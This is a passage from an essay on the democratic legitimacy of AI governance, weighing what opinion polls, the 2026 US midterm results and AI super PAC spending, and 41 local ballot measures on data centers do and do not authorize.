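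Sargent and colleagues defend surveys on more practical grounds, arguing that institutions for governing AI need public support to be seen as legitimate and that even well-designed rules can meet resistance without it. They are probably right, but public support provides legitimacy only in the sociological sense, meaning that people accept an institution's authority.

Public opinion seems more useful for testing a claim than for authorizing someone to act. If an American official said the world was content to let Washington decide how to regulate AI, Pew's results would be good evidence against that. But if the EU announced that it would regulate AI for Kenya because most Kenyans trusted it, Kenyans could reasonably object that they had never agreed to this.

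Advocates can also cite polls without claiming to represent anyone. Aguirre needs no mandate to report how the Americans in his institute's poll answered, because that is a factual claim anyone can check.

### What the midterms authorized

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 3, 2026 election. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centers helped shape important races and that super PACs favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

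The industry's election record depends on which races one counts. Most of the seats where crypto and AI committees spent money were safe, and their candidates won there. But White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side in those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Ten days after the election, White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, still found that most of the money in competitive races had gone to losers. These totals combine two industries, so they can't show how AI money did by itself.

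Stan reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and that the committees' biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, failed. Public First, the network that wants stronger safeguards, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that groups on the safety side had done well, although Public First had lost its most expensive race, over Alex Bores, months earlier.

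The industry wasted a lot of money, but this was a very good election for Democrats, and a Republican who lost in South Carolina might have lost without any help from AI companies. Transformer's analysis concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Likewise, a candidate's victory in a safe seat is weak evidence that voters like the industry.

Voters authorized members of Congress to make federal law, including on AI, until their terms end. They gave no authority to Public First or Leading the Future, and a committee does not gain any by backing a winning candidate.

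The election also shows that authorization can exist without trust. A month earlier, Americans had told the pollsters behind the 64 percent figure that they had little confidence in either party to manage AI. They then gave one of those parties control of Congress. Members of Congress now have a right to legislate on AI that no expert has, however trusted, and voters can remove them if they do it badly.

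### Forty-one votes on data centers

On the same day, some communities voted directly on AI's physical infrastructure. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states, most of which would restrict data centers. Voters sided against data centers on almost every measure. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

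These votes come closer to a real mandate on AI than any poll does, because residents answered a specific question through a procedure they accept, and local officials can act on the result. But the mandate covers only their own community. A town that refuses a building can't stop a training run, and the developer may build in the next county instead, where residents had no vote on the measure that displaced the project.

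The results are also weak evidence of public views on extinction risk. Capital B reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* describes a poll in which 18 percent of people cited water, 18 percent energy and 14 percent broader environmental effects, while 14 percent gave negative views of AI itself as their top concern. That last group could have been thinking of jobs or deepfakes rather than extinction.

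Many people would also change their minds about a data center in return for local benefits. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) tested a package that included lower electric bills, subsidized internet, 500 local jobs, school funding and protections for water. With the full package, 50 percent supported a data center and 24 percent opposed it. People won over by these benefits probably weren't objecting because they feared human extinction.

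A vote against the data center can reveal little about whether the voter worries about extinction. In an invented example, 300 of a town's 1,000 voters worry about extinction. Of those 300, 210 (70 percent) vote against the data center, as do 420 (60 percent) of the other 700. A third of the opponents are therefore worried about extinction, compared with 30 percent of all voters.

The towns aren't a random sample either, since people usually organize such a measure where a project is already disputed. A ballot question about superintelligence itself would be much better evidence, although it would still cover only the place that held it.
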